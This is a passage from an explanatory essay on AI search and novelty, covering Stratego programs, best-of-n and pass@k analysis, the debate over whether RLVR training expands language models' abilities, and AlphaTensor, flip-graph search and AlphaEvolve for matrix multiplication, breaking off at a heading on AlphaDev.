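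Ataraxos, a newer Stratego program, uses search again. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, combined self-play training with search during the game and adapted both to hidden information. They report vastly superhuman play for a few thousand dollars of computing, whereas earlier projects had spent millions and fallen short of the best humans. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that Ataraxos was the first AI system to beat top-ranked human players by a large margin.

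Ataraxos differs from DeepNash in its training as well as its search, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of each. Strong play doesn't always require search during the game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, reached superhuman play in a real-time strategy game, also with hidden information, by training a network through plain self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. All of these results concern strength and don't establish whether the strategies were new, because a program can win by such margins with unfamiliar strategies or by playing familiar ones with fewer mistakes.

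### What move 37 did not show

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has often presented move 37 as evidence that AI can be creative, and his company has a commercial interest in that reading. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box, but writes that for true invention a system would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, as well as find a new strategy within it.

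AlphaGo's selection rule can raise a move from a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 to the top of the list of legal moves, but it cannot add moves to the list. This is close to Boden's distinction between exploring a space of ideas and transforming it. A search for a new game would first need a way to generate candidate rules, and then a way to evaluate their depth and elegance, which can't be judged from the result of a finished game.

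## Drawing more samples from a language model and training on the best

A language model can generate candidates for almost anything that people write down, including the rules of a new game, so it is not limited to a fixed list of legal moves as AlphaGo is. The simplest way to search with one is best-of-n, which means sampling several complete answers and keeping the best. Developers can also train the model on the best answers so that it produces good ones more often. Both methods start from answers the model already gives, and researchers disagree about how far training can move a model away from them.

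### How far best-of-n moves from the model

If no two answers ever tie, a short formula gives the KL divergence between the answers that best-of-n selects and the model's ordinary answers. Give each answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score below it. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n answers ranks below $t$ only if all n of them do, which happens with probability $t^n$, so its rank has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

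$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du \;=\; \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The middle step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of n answers. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Samples | Divergence in nats | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 18.5 |

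Increasing the number of samples 10,000-fold, from a hundred to a million, moves the output only about 3.5 times as far. Best-of-n also can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before, because it can return an answer only if one of the n draws produces it. If the model gives some answer once in a billion attempts, a search with a million samples will return it at most once in a thousand searches, even with a perfect evaluator. Independent sampling still scales better than the search in the AlphaGo example, since reaching an answer 10 times less likely takes only 10 times as many draws, while reaching a move 10 times less likely took about 100 times as many simulations.

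In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. They also showed that it is nearly exact only when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the n samples. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. The divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats (one bit) however many samples one draws, while the formula's value grows without limit.

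Something similar happens whenever the evaluator only passes or fails an answer. If 1% of a model's answers pass, the divergence levels off at 4.6 nats, the surprisal of a pass. Once the search has enough samples to find a passing answer reliably, further samples change nothing. Best-of-n keeps diverging from the model only if the evaluator can keep distinguishing good answers from slightly better ones.

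The slow growth also depends on the direction of the divergence. The reverse divergence averages over the model's ordinary answers instead of the selected ones. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds it at $n - 1 - \log n$, or about 94 nats for a hundred samples. Best-of-n therefore stops producing most of the model's usual answers much faster than it starts producing unusual ones.

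Surprisal is a poor measure of whether a long answer contains a new idea. In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues measured a small reasoning model whose answers to maths problems averaged about 10,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), with an average uncertainty of 0.44 nats per token, which multiply to roughly 4,600 nats per answer. Almost every long answer is therefore unprecedented word for word even before any selection, just as almost every Go game is. It is more useful to ask whether a model can solve problems it could not solve before.

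### Counting the problems a model can solve

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the $c$ correct ones and use the estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random set of k of those samples includes a correct one. With 3 correct answers in 100 samples, for example, pass@10 is 27%. The measure credits the model even if nobody could have picked out the right answer, so it describes what the model can reach and not how useful it is.

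Most of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. Like AlphaGo Zero's training loop, RLVR uses the results of a search to update the prior.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks that range from school word problems to competition questions. The paper also tested models on programming and on mathematical questions about images.

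With one sample per problem, the RLVR models did better. As the number of samples per problem (k) grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models (the versions before RLVR) overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

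An example with two problems shows how such a crossover arises. Suppose the base model solves one problem in 50% of samples and the other in 1%, and training changes these rates to 95% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but the base model overtakes the trained model at five samples per problem. Average pass@100 is 82% for the base model and 50% for the trained model.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) concentrates probability on reasoning the base model could already produce. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. That is thin support for their claim that all the trained model's reasoning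 paths were already present in the base model. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its own base model at every number of samples per problem they tested.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RLVR changed the probabilities of opening steps 11 to 16 times as much as those of later steps, and the model could still complete alternative solutions once it was started on them. Interventions on the opening steps restored up to 38% of the solution coverage without lowering pass@1. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning on training problems converges on a small number of rigid patterns. Both results suggest that this kind of search often makes a model's approaches more uniform, even as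 its success rate improves.

### ProRL and the invisible leash

One objection was that Yue and colleagues tested training runs that were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with several measures to keep it exploring. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), the ProRL team argues that prolonged training can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

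Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested its models with up to 16,384 samples per question. ProRL's training had included puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection, and the trained model generally wrote its answers in the format the checking program required. The base model often didn't, so Wu and colleagues first clarified the instructions and accepted other ways of writing the same answer. The table gives the percentage of questions solved on six of the puzzle types.

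| Puzzle type | Base, 1 sample | ProRL, 1 sample | Largest k | Base, largest k | ProRL, largest k | Base ahead from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power functions | 46.5 | 62.4 | 1,024 | 100 | 90.1 | k = 16 |
| Family relationships | 14.0 | 84.0 | 1,024 | 100 | 88.0 | k = 128 |
| Leg counting | 4.0 | 28.0 | 1,024 | 40.0 | 30.0 | k = 256 |
| Dice | 0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 | never |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 | never |
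| Boxnet | 2.4 | 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 | never |

The dice row shows that comparing models on only a few samples can be misleading. With four samples per question, the base model solved nothing and ProRL solved 82%, but with more samples the base model solved every question too. On Boxnet, where answers must follow a strict data format, ProRL stayed ahead at every sample count.

On standard benchmarks, losses outnumbered gains. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Losses also exceeded gains in the overall totals for the seven other models compared, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

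Wu and colleagues call this pattern the "invisible leash", in which training makes existing successes more reliable but the model loses access to other correct solutions. Training is also limited in what it can add, because a model can only be rewarded for answers it produces. In theory it could produce almost any answer, since a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero, but in practice an answer that would take a billion attempts to appear will not appear in training.

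Wu and colleagues also worked out how ideal training would change a model's answers to a single question if it rewarded correct answers and otherwise kept the model as close as possible to the base model. It would multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, because a pass/fail reward scores all correct answers equally. Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method 0.9% of the time and by an unusual one 0.1% of the time. Training that brings its success rate to 50% would raise these to 45% and 5%. The unusual method becomes 50 times more likely, but the familiar one is still nine times as common.

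This calculation can't explain the losses, though, because under ideal training pass@k never falls. Real training differs in at least two ways. The model learns from a limited number of samples, and it uses the same network for all problems, so a change that helps with one can hurt another. Sharing a network can also let practice on easy problems help with hard ones, which the calculation leaves out because it treats each question separately.

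### Solutions the base model never produced

Abdulsalam and colleagues built a task in which they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them, such as one that replaces "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to shrink a long string to a single target letter. They rewarded only correctly formatted answers that ended in the right letter, and the model had to finish within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded this limit.

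The original model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 samples each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems in these groups with 16 samples. It did so by merging steps. For example, if "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", a merged step shrinks "bae" directly to "a". The model's original training data contained only single-rule steps. Merged steps became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps.

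Training only on successful answers worked less well than reinforcement learning. It improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. An answer can reach the right letter despite an invalid step, and a model trained to copy successful answers learns the invalid step too. Reinforcement learning also used the failures, so steps that appeared more often in failed attempts became less likely. Both methods produced many shortcuts, but reinforcement learning was much better at keeping the valid ones.

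The team repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved the test circuits, even with 1,024 samples each. With 16 samples each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels, respectively, and every solution used at least one valid merged step. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a type of simplification that training had never demonstrated or required.

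*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides' results. The chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step of a 20-step solution right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of attempts. Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore lead a model to complete solutions that the base model would practically never produce. In Boden's terms these solutions are new combinations, and the merged rewriting steps can fairly be described the same way.

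The base model must already produce the steps that reinforcement learning combines. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the original training so that shrinking steps rarely followed one another, reinforcement learning never reliably produced the merged steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training can settle on a worse method that sometimes reaches the right answer by luck if the base model is too unlikely to choose the right step.

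Agents that use tools might have more room to improve, because what they learn from one search can shape the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 questions that each required two dependent searches. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 and the base agent 77, and the gap widened as the number of attempts grew. But the difference comes from five questions gained and one lost, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

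### Why the results disagree

The strength of a claim that a model "never" produces a solution depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails 64 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures the limit is about 0.3%, and after 8,192 it is 0.04%. The result from Zhai and colleagues is therefore much weaker evidence of new ability than the one from Abdulsalam and colleagues. Yue's crossovers also often came at more than 64 samples.

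More attempts make a lucky guess more likely. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 questions it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. The samples are small, but the same crossovers appeared in programming, where guessing an answer that passes every test is nearly impossible. Guessing probably inflates base models' scores on some benchmarks but accounts for only part of the pattern. Wu and colleagues note that RLVR looks better on measures that require both the reasoning and the answer to be correct.

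The choice of task matters at least as much. On MATH500, a widely used benchmark, ProRL's base model solved 99.6% of problems with 8,192 samples, which left almost nothing new to find. The rewriting task left more room for new methods because its length limit ruled out the ordinary one on hard problems. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning gave models a large lead at small k that narrowed towards k = 256, as one would expect if training mostly makes stored facts easier to recall.

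Researchers also interpret similar numbers in opposite ways. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that training raised first-try accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That is reasonable for the 94.5%, but the 2.4-point gain is consistent with a modest expansion of the model's abilities. Their stronger evidence is that simple detectors of reasoning errors, applied to the model's internal activity, worked about equally well at all 13 stages of training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), however, identified 13 reasoning-related internal features that emerged only during training.

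A single run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can both make a model's existing solutions more likely and let it solve new problems, so as of late 2026 neither "RLVR only sharpens" nor "RLVR expands" holds in general. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some unsolved ones became solvable within 256 samples, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable, offsetting those gains. On standard mathematics benchmarks, the losses usually outweigh the gains. The evidence for new solutions is strongest on tasks that reward combining steps, where it is fairly convincing.

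Whether the gains level off seems to depend partly on how many attempts the model makes at each problem during training. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had stopped improving. With 16 attempts per problem, further training brought marginal gains at first, but between 56 and 134 hours the mathematics score slipped from 62.08 to 62.02 and the Reasoning Gym score fell from 62.10 to 61.45. With 512 attempts, the model took about 98 hours to surpass the 16-attempt run's 134-hour scores on mathematics, code and puzzles. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the extra attempts found unfamiliar solutions. The experiments in this dispute also involve models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how far much larger training runs have changed the leading commercial models, including those that now produce proofs of open mathematical problems.

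### Why tree search is hard to apply to text

A search like AlphaGo's could in principle find unlikely answers more efficiently than drawing whole answers at random, because it concentrates on promising beginnings. This is difficult to do with text for two reasons.

The first is the number of possible next steps. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training. Doing the same for each token of a 10,000-token answer would take 16 million runs of the network, enough to draw about 1,600 complete answers independently. Much of this search would also be wasted, because many alternative tokens change only the wording. A search could branch over whole steps of reasoning instead, but no rulebook lists the possible steps, so the model has to propose them, and the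 search is limited to those it tends to generate. The Countdown results suggest that a search should branch mainly at the opening, where RLVR removes most of the variety.

The second obstacle is that we have no reliable way to score a partial answer. AlphaGo's value network could score a position in the middle of a game because it had learned from millions of positions with known results. It is much harder to tell whether half an argument will lead to a correct conclusion. One can have the model finish the argument many times and count the successes, but each attempt may take thousands of tokens. One can also train a second model to score each step, but *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this can make training substantially more expensive. A search that selects strongly for high scores will also favour steps that the second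 model wrongly rates highly. Formal proof languages help only in part, since a checker can reject an invalid step at once but cannot determine whether a valid step helps complete the proof.

Without a tree search, a language model has to learn from whole answers. *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about rebuilding AlphaGo, explains why this is difficult. Simple reinforcement learning has to identify which of more than 100,000 tokens led to a correct answer, while AlphaGo's search suggests a better move at every turn.

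Rare ideas are especially hard to learn when a model is trained on whole answers. Suppose a model starts a problem with an unusual but sound approach once in 1,000 attempts, and carries it through correctly one time in ten. A tree search with a good evaluator could identify the promising start and explore it further. Training on whole answers rewards the approach only when the rest of the answer also succeeds, which happens once in 10,000 attempts. If the model makes 16 attempts each time the problem comes up, it succeeds this way about once in every 625 times the problem comes up. With 512 attempts, it does so about once in every 20.

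## Searching for new algorithms: AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve

An algorithm for one small, fixed task is easier to search for than a chain of reasoning in words. A search can build the algorithm from a short list of allowed steps, and a program can often check that it is right for every possible input. Google DeepMind has used these advantages in three systems. AlphaTensor (2022) looks for ways to multiply matrices, AlphaDev (2023) looks for short sorting routines, and AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to rewrite programs of many kinds. All three found previously unpublished algorithms. Other researchers have worked on some of the same problems with much simpler searches. Their results help to separate the effect of more computation from the effect of a better representation of the problem or a better starting point.

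### Matrix multiplication as a sum of simple terms

A matrix is a grid of numbers. When two 2×2 matrices are multiplied, each of the four entries in the result is a sum of two products, such as $c_{11}=a_{11}b_{11}+a_{12}b_{21}$, so the ordinary method takes eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1&=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_5&=(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
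m_2&=(a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6&=(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_3&=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7&=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
m_4&=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})
\end{aligned}$$

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11}&=m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12}&=m_3+m_5\\
c_{21}&=m_2+m_4 & c_{22}&=m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6
\end{aligned}$$

In $m_2+m_4$, for example, the two $a_{22}b_{11}$ terms cancel and leave $a_{21}b_{11}+a_{22}b_{21}$, which is the correct entry.

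Strassen's method needs 18 additions where the ordinary one needs four, but it is faster for large matrices. One can cut a large matrix into four blocks, treat each block as an entry, and repeat the process inside the blocks. Multiplying two large blocks takes far longer than adding them, so the number of multiplications determines the speed. If a method multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications, repeating it on blocks multiplies N×N matrices in time proportional to $N^{\log_n R}$. The exponent is 3 for the ordinary method and about 2.807 for Strassen's.

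To turn matrix multiplication into a search problem, mathematicians write it as a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones. The three axes list the entries of the first matrix, the second matrix and the result, and a 1 marks each product that belongs in a given entry of the result. For 2×2 matrices the table has 64 cells, eight of which hold a 1. Each of Strassen's seven products corresponds to a simple kind of table called rank-one, and the seven add up to the full table. An algorithm with R multiplications is therefore a way of splitting the tensor into R rank-one tables. A program can check any proposed algorithm exactly by adding up its tables.

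Finding the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices is very hard. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) notes that mathematicians have proved that seven is the minimum for 2×2 matrices and that Strassen's method is essentially the only one that achieves it. For 3×3 matrices, the best known method has used 23 multiplications since 1976, while the best proof shows only that at least 19 are needed.

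### AlphaTensor

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the problem into a single-player game. The game starts with the full tensor, and on each move the player chooses one simple term to subtract from what remains. If nothing is left, the terms played so far form a correct algorithm. The player loses one point per move, so the best game is the shortest. A player who reaches the move limit with something left over loses further points, based on an upper bound on how many more terms the remainder would need.

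AlphaTensor plays this game with a neural network and a Monte Carlo tree search, much as AlphaGo Zero plays Go. Most interesting matrix sizes allow more than $10^{12}$ moves, compared with about 250 in Go. AlphaGo gave every legal move some prior probability, so a long enough search would have examined them all. AlphaTensor's network instead draws a limited number of candidate moves when a position enters the tree, and the search chooses among those, so more simulations from that position can't find a move that the network did not draw.

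The team therefore added variety in other ways. They rewrote each tensor in about 100,000 randomly chosen coordinate systems and had AlphaTensor play in all of them. An algorithm found in any one system can be converted back to the original, so AlphaTensor needed to succeed in only one. The team also had the search rate positions by their better-than-average outcomes, because a single excellent game mattered more than a good average.

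None of the training data came from human algorithms. Splitting a tensor into simple terms is hard, but adding terms up is easy, so the team generated 5 million random sets of terms, added up each set and trained the network to recover the terms from the sum. The network also learned from its own games. Combining the two kinds of training worked much better than using either alone. The full run took a week, with 1,600 copies of the program playing in parallel.

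AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and the 23-multiplication method for 3×3 matrices. Its best-known new result is for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 49 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 to 76, but 4×4 matrices still took 49. Combining its algorithms improved the records for more than 70 larger matrix sizes.

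Before AlphaTensor, the only known 49-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices was Strassen's method applied twice. AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 others in ordinary arithmetic. No symmetry of the problem turns any of them into another, so they are new in a fairly strict sense, but they only match Strassen's multiplication count and don't improve on it.

The best new algorithm can depend on what the evaluator measures. When the team added running time on a particular chip to the reward, AlphaTensor found 4×4 block methods that ran faster than Strassen's. These methods used more additions, but the compiler could merge the operations efficiently. Methods tuned for one chip did not work as well on another.

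In one case, Fawzi and colleagues derived a general method from AlphaTensor's solutions. The task was to multiply a skew-symmetric matrix (one that changes sign when reflected across its diagonal) by a list of numbers. They saw a pattern in the solutions for sizes 3 to 6, extended it to every size and proved that it works. For large matrices, the method needs about half as many multiplications as the best earlier one.

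### Flip graphs

AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. In the same month that AlphaTensor was published, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer announced a method with 95 in a note titled *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times5}$ is still not the end* (2022). The letters in the title are the initials of AlphaTensor's authors.

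Their search uses no neural network. Write each simple term as a product $abc$, where $a$ combines entries of the first matrix, $b$ combines entries of the second, and $c$ records where the product goes in the result. If two terms share a factor, one can rewrite them as

$$abc+ab'c' \;=\; a(b+b')c+ab'(c'-c).$$

This step is called a flip. The two sides are equal, so a flip turns one correct algorithm into another with the same number of multiplications. After enough flips, two terms may become similar enough to merge, as in $abc+ab'c=a(b+b')c$, which saves a multiplication. The program takes random flips and merges terms whenever it can. Every step preserves correctness, so the program only has to score the number of terms. It can take 100 million steps within minutes.

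In this representation, Strassen's method is only eight steps from the ordinary one. A discovery that surprised mathematicians can therefore be close to the textbook method when distance is counted in flips, so how novel an algorithm looks depends on which changes count as a single step.

For some matrix sizes, the random walk's result depended on where it started. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, it got no lower than 97 multiplications when it started from the ordinary method. It reached 95 within seconds when it started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication method, which it had not found by itself. But for 4×4 by 4×5 matrices modulo 2, the walk started from the ordinary method and reached 60, well below AlphaTensor's 63.

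Some methods found modulo 2 also extend to ordinary arithmetic. In this way, Kauers and Moosbauer improved the 5×5 record from 98 multiplications to 97 and the 4×4 by 4×5 record from 63 to 62. But none of their more than 100,000 methods for 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications could be extended.

For 3×3 matrices, extra search soon stopped reducing the number of multiplications. Over 95% of random walks of up to 10 million steps found a method that uses 23 multiplications, but none found one that uses 22. The walks did find more than 64,000 different methods that use 23, counting methods related by a symmetry as the same.

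*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) summarises several later improvements to flip-graph search. Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima added a "plus" step that temporarily increases the number of terms, which helps a walk escape dead ends. Moosbauer and Poole restricted the search to methods with certain symmetries. This excluded all other methods but made the graph much smaller, and they improved the 5×5 and 6×6 records. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) connects the graphs for different matrix sizes, so that a good method for one size can become the starting point for another.

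Medley and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of more computation. Their program runs on a graphics processor and takes over a billion steps per second, about 380 times as many as the previous graphics-processor search for 7×7 matrices. It found a 7×7 method modulo 2 with 245 multiplications, three fewer than the previous record. They also introduced a more general kind of flip, which roughly halved the time needed to find a 47-multiplication 4×4 method, so the gain did not come from speed alone. For very large matrices, the new 7×7 method is slower than Strassen's because its exponent, about 2.827, is higher.

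They also proved that, modulo 2, flips and plus steps connect every correct method to every other. A walk can therefore reach any method from any starting point in principle, but the starting point can still determine which methods it finds in a realistic amount of time.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that searches over computer programs. It works as follows:

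1. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve selects a program from its archive, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes specific edits. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.
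4. The evaluator runs the edited program, usually on easier tests first so that it can drop failures cheaply.
5. The archive stores promising programs and their scores, and the cycle repeats.

The archive balances quality against variety in the programs it keeps, because a search that always edits its current best can get stuck. Novikov and colleagues also found that optimizing for several scores at once often improved results even when they cared about only one. They suggest this is because programs that do well on different scores tend to have different structures, which gives the language model a wider range of examples.

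AlphaEvolve searched for matrix multiplication methods indirectly, by rewriting a program that looks for them. The starting program was a standard optimiser that begins with random numbers in each term and adjusts them gradually until the terms nearly add up to the tensor. The evaluator rounded the numbers to the nearest whole or half number to get exact solutions. It scored each program by the smallest number of terms the program reached and by how many of its random starts reached that number.

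The published example took 15 rounds of edits, which added random noise that fades during the run, a penalty that pulls numbers towards whole and half values, and a step that occasionally replaces numbers at random. Novikov and colleagues describe several of the changes as original ideas. Individually, most of them resemble standard techniques in numerical optimisation, so the evolved program looks more like a new combination than a new principle, although the multiplication methods it found were new.

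The best known of them uses 48 multiplications to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. AlphaTensor could not have found this method with any amount of extra search, because in ordinary arithmetic its terms could contain only whole numbers from −2 to 2. Finding it required a different representation. Fawzi and colleagues had warned that a fixed list of numbers might exclude efficient algorithms.

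### Was 48 a record?

Novikov and colleagues call the 48-multiplication method the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting in 56 years, and Hassabis has called it AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment". The claim is true only with the qualifier "in this setting", because AlphaTensor had already found a method that needs 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, and methods with fewer than 49 were known for ordinary numbers.

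A trick that the mathematician Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 shows how. To multiply a row $x$ by a column $y$, each with four entries, one can use

$$\begin{aligned}
\textstyle\sum_i x_iy_i={}&(x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1)+(x_3+y_4)(x_4+y_3)\\
&-x_1x_2-x_3x_4-y_1y_2-y_3y_4.
\end{aligned}$$

Each of the 16 entries in the result needs its own first two products, which makes 32. The products of $x$ values are the same for every entry in a row, and the products of $y$ values are the same for every entry in a column, so they add only two for each of the four rows and four columns. That adds 16, for a total of 48.

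However, the trick relies on $xy=yx$, which holds for numbers but not generally for matrices, so one can't apply the method recursively to blocks. Novikov and colleagues mention such methods in a footnote and exclude them for this reason. The exclusion is fair if the aim is to multiply large matrices, but without it, using 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices is not new. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) applies the random-walk approach to methods that may use $xy=yx$. It also cites a 2025 paper by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic with a 48-multiplication method that needs neither complex numbers nor $xy=yx$.

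Applying the 48-multiplication method recursively to blocks lowers the exponent from Strassen's 2.807 to about 2.792. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the result a historical breakthrough. Theorists already had methods with exponents below 2.372 by 2022, though they are not practical. The result is a real advance for small, reusable methods but a minor one for the general theory of matrix multiplication.

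The table compares the three approaches by the number of multiplications. A dash marks a case that AlphaEvolve's published results do not cover.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | First flip graphs | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | ordinary | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 | – |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | ordinary | 49 | 49 | 49 | 48 |
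| 4×4 by 4×5 | modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 | – |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 | – |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 | 93 |

AlphaEvolve only matched the existing record of 93 for 5×5 matrices. In September 2026, Medley and colleagues still credited flip-graph searches with the modulo 2 records for 5×5 and 6×6 matrices, and their own 245 is the newest for 7×7. So the most general and computationally demanding system does not hold all the records, and flip-graph searches, which are random walks, remain competitive where the numbers are restricted to 0 and 1. This restriction helps because it makes terms more likely to share a factor, which makes more flips possible.

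### Better proposals or more samples

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models to evolve single functions of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or weaken one part of a system at a time, and found that AlphaEvolve did better with a better language model. This suggests better proposals can replace a lot of search. But AlphaEvolve also differs from FunSearch in its prompts, evaluation and program size, so the drop from millions of samples to thousands can't be credited to the language model alone.

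The results also depended on the starting program. The 4×4 result came from a simple initial program, but for some other matrix sizes the team got better results by adding their own ideas to that program.

The team also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Novikov and colleagues think many matched answers were already optimal. Some gains were tiny, with one bound falling from 0.380926 to 0.380924. A later paper on the same system, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), lists several open-source programs that follow the same general approach, which other researchers can use to run similar comparisons.

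### AlphaDev and the shorter sorting routine

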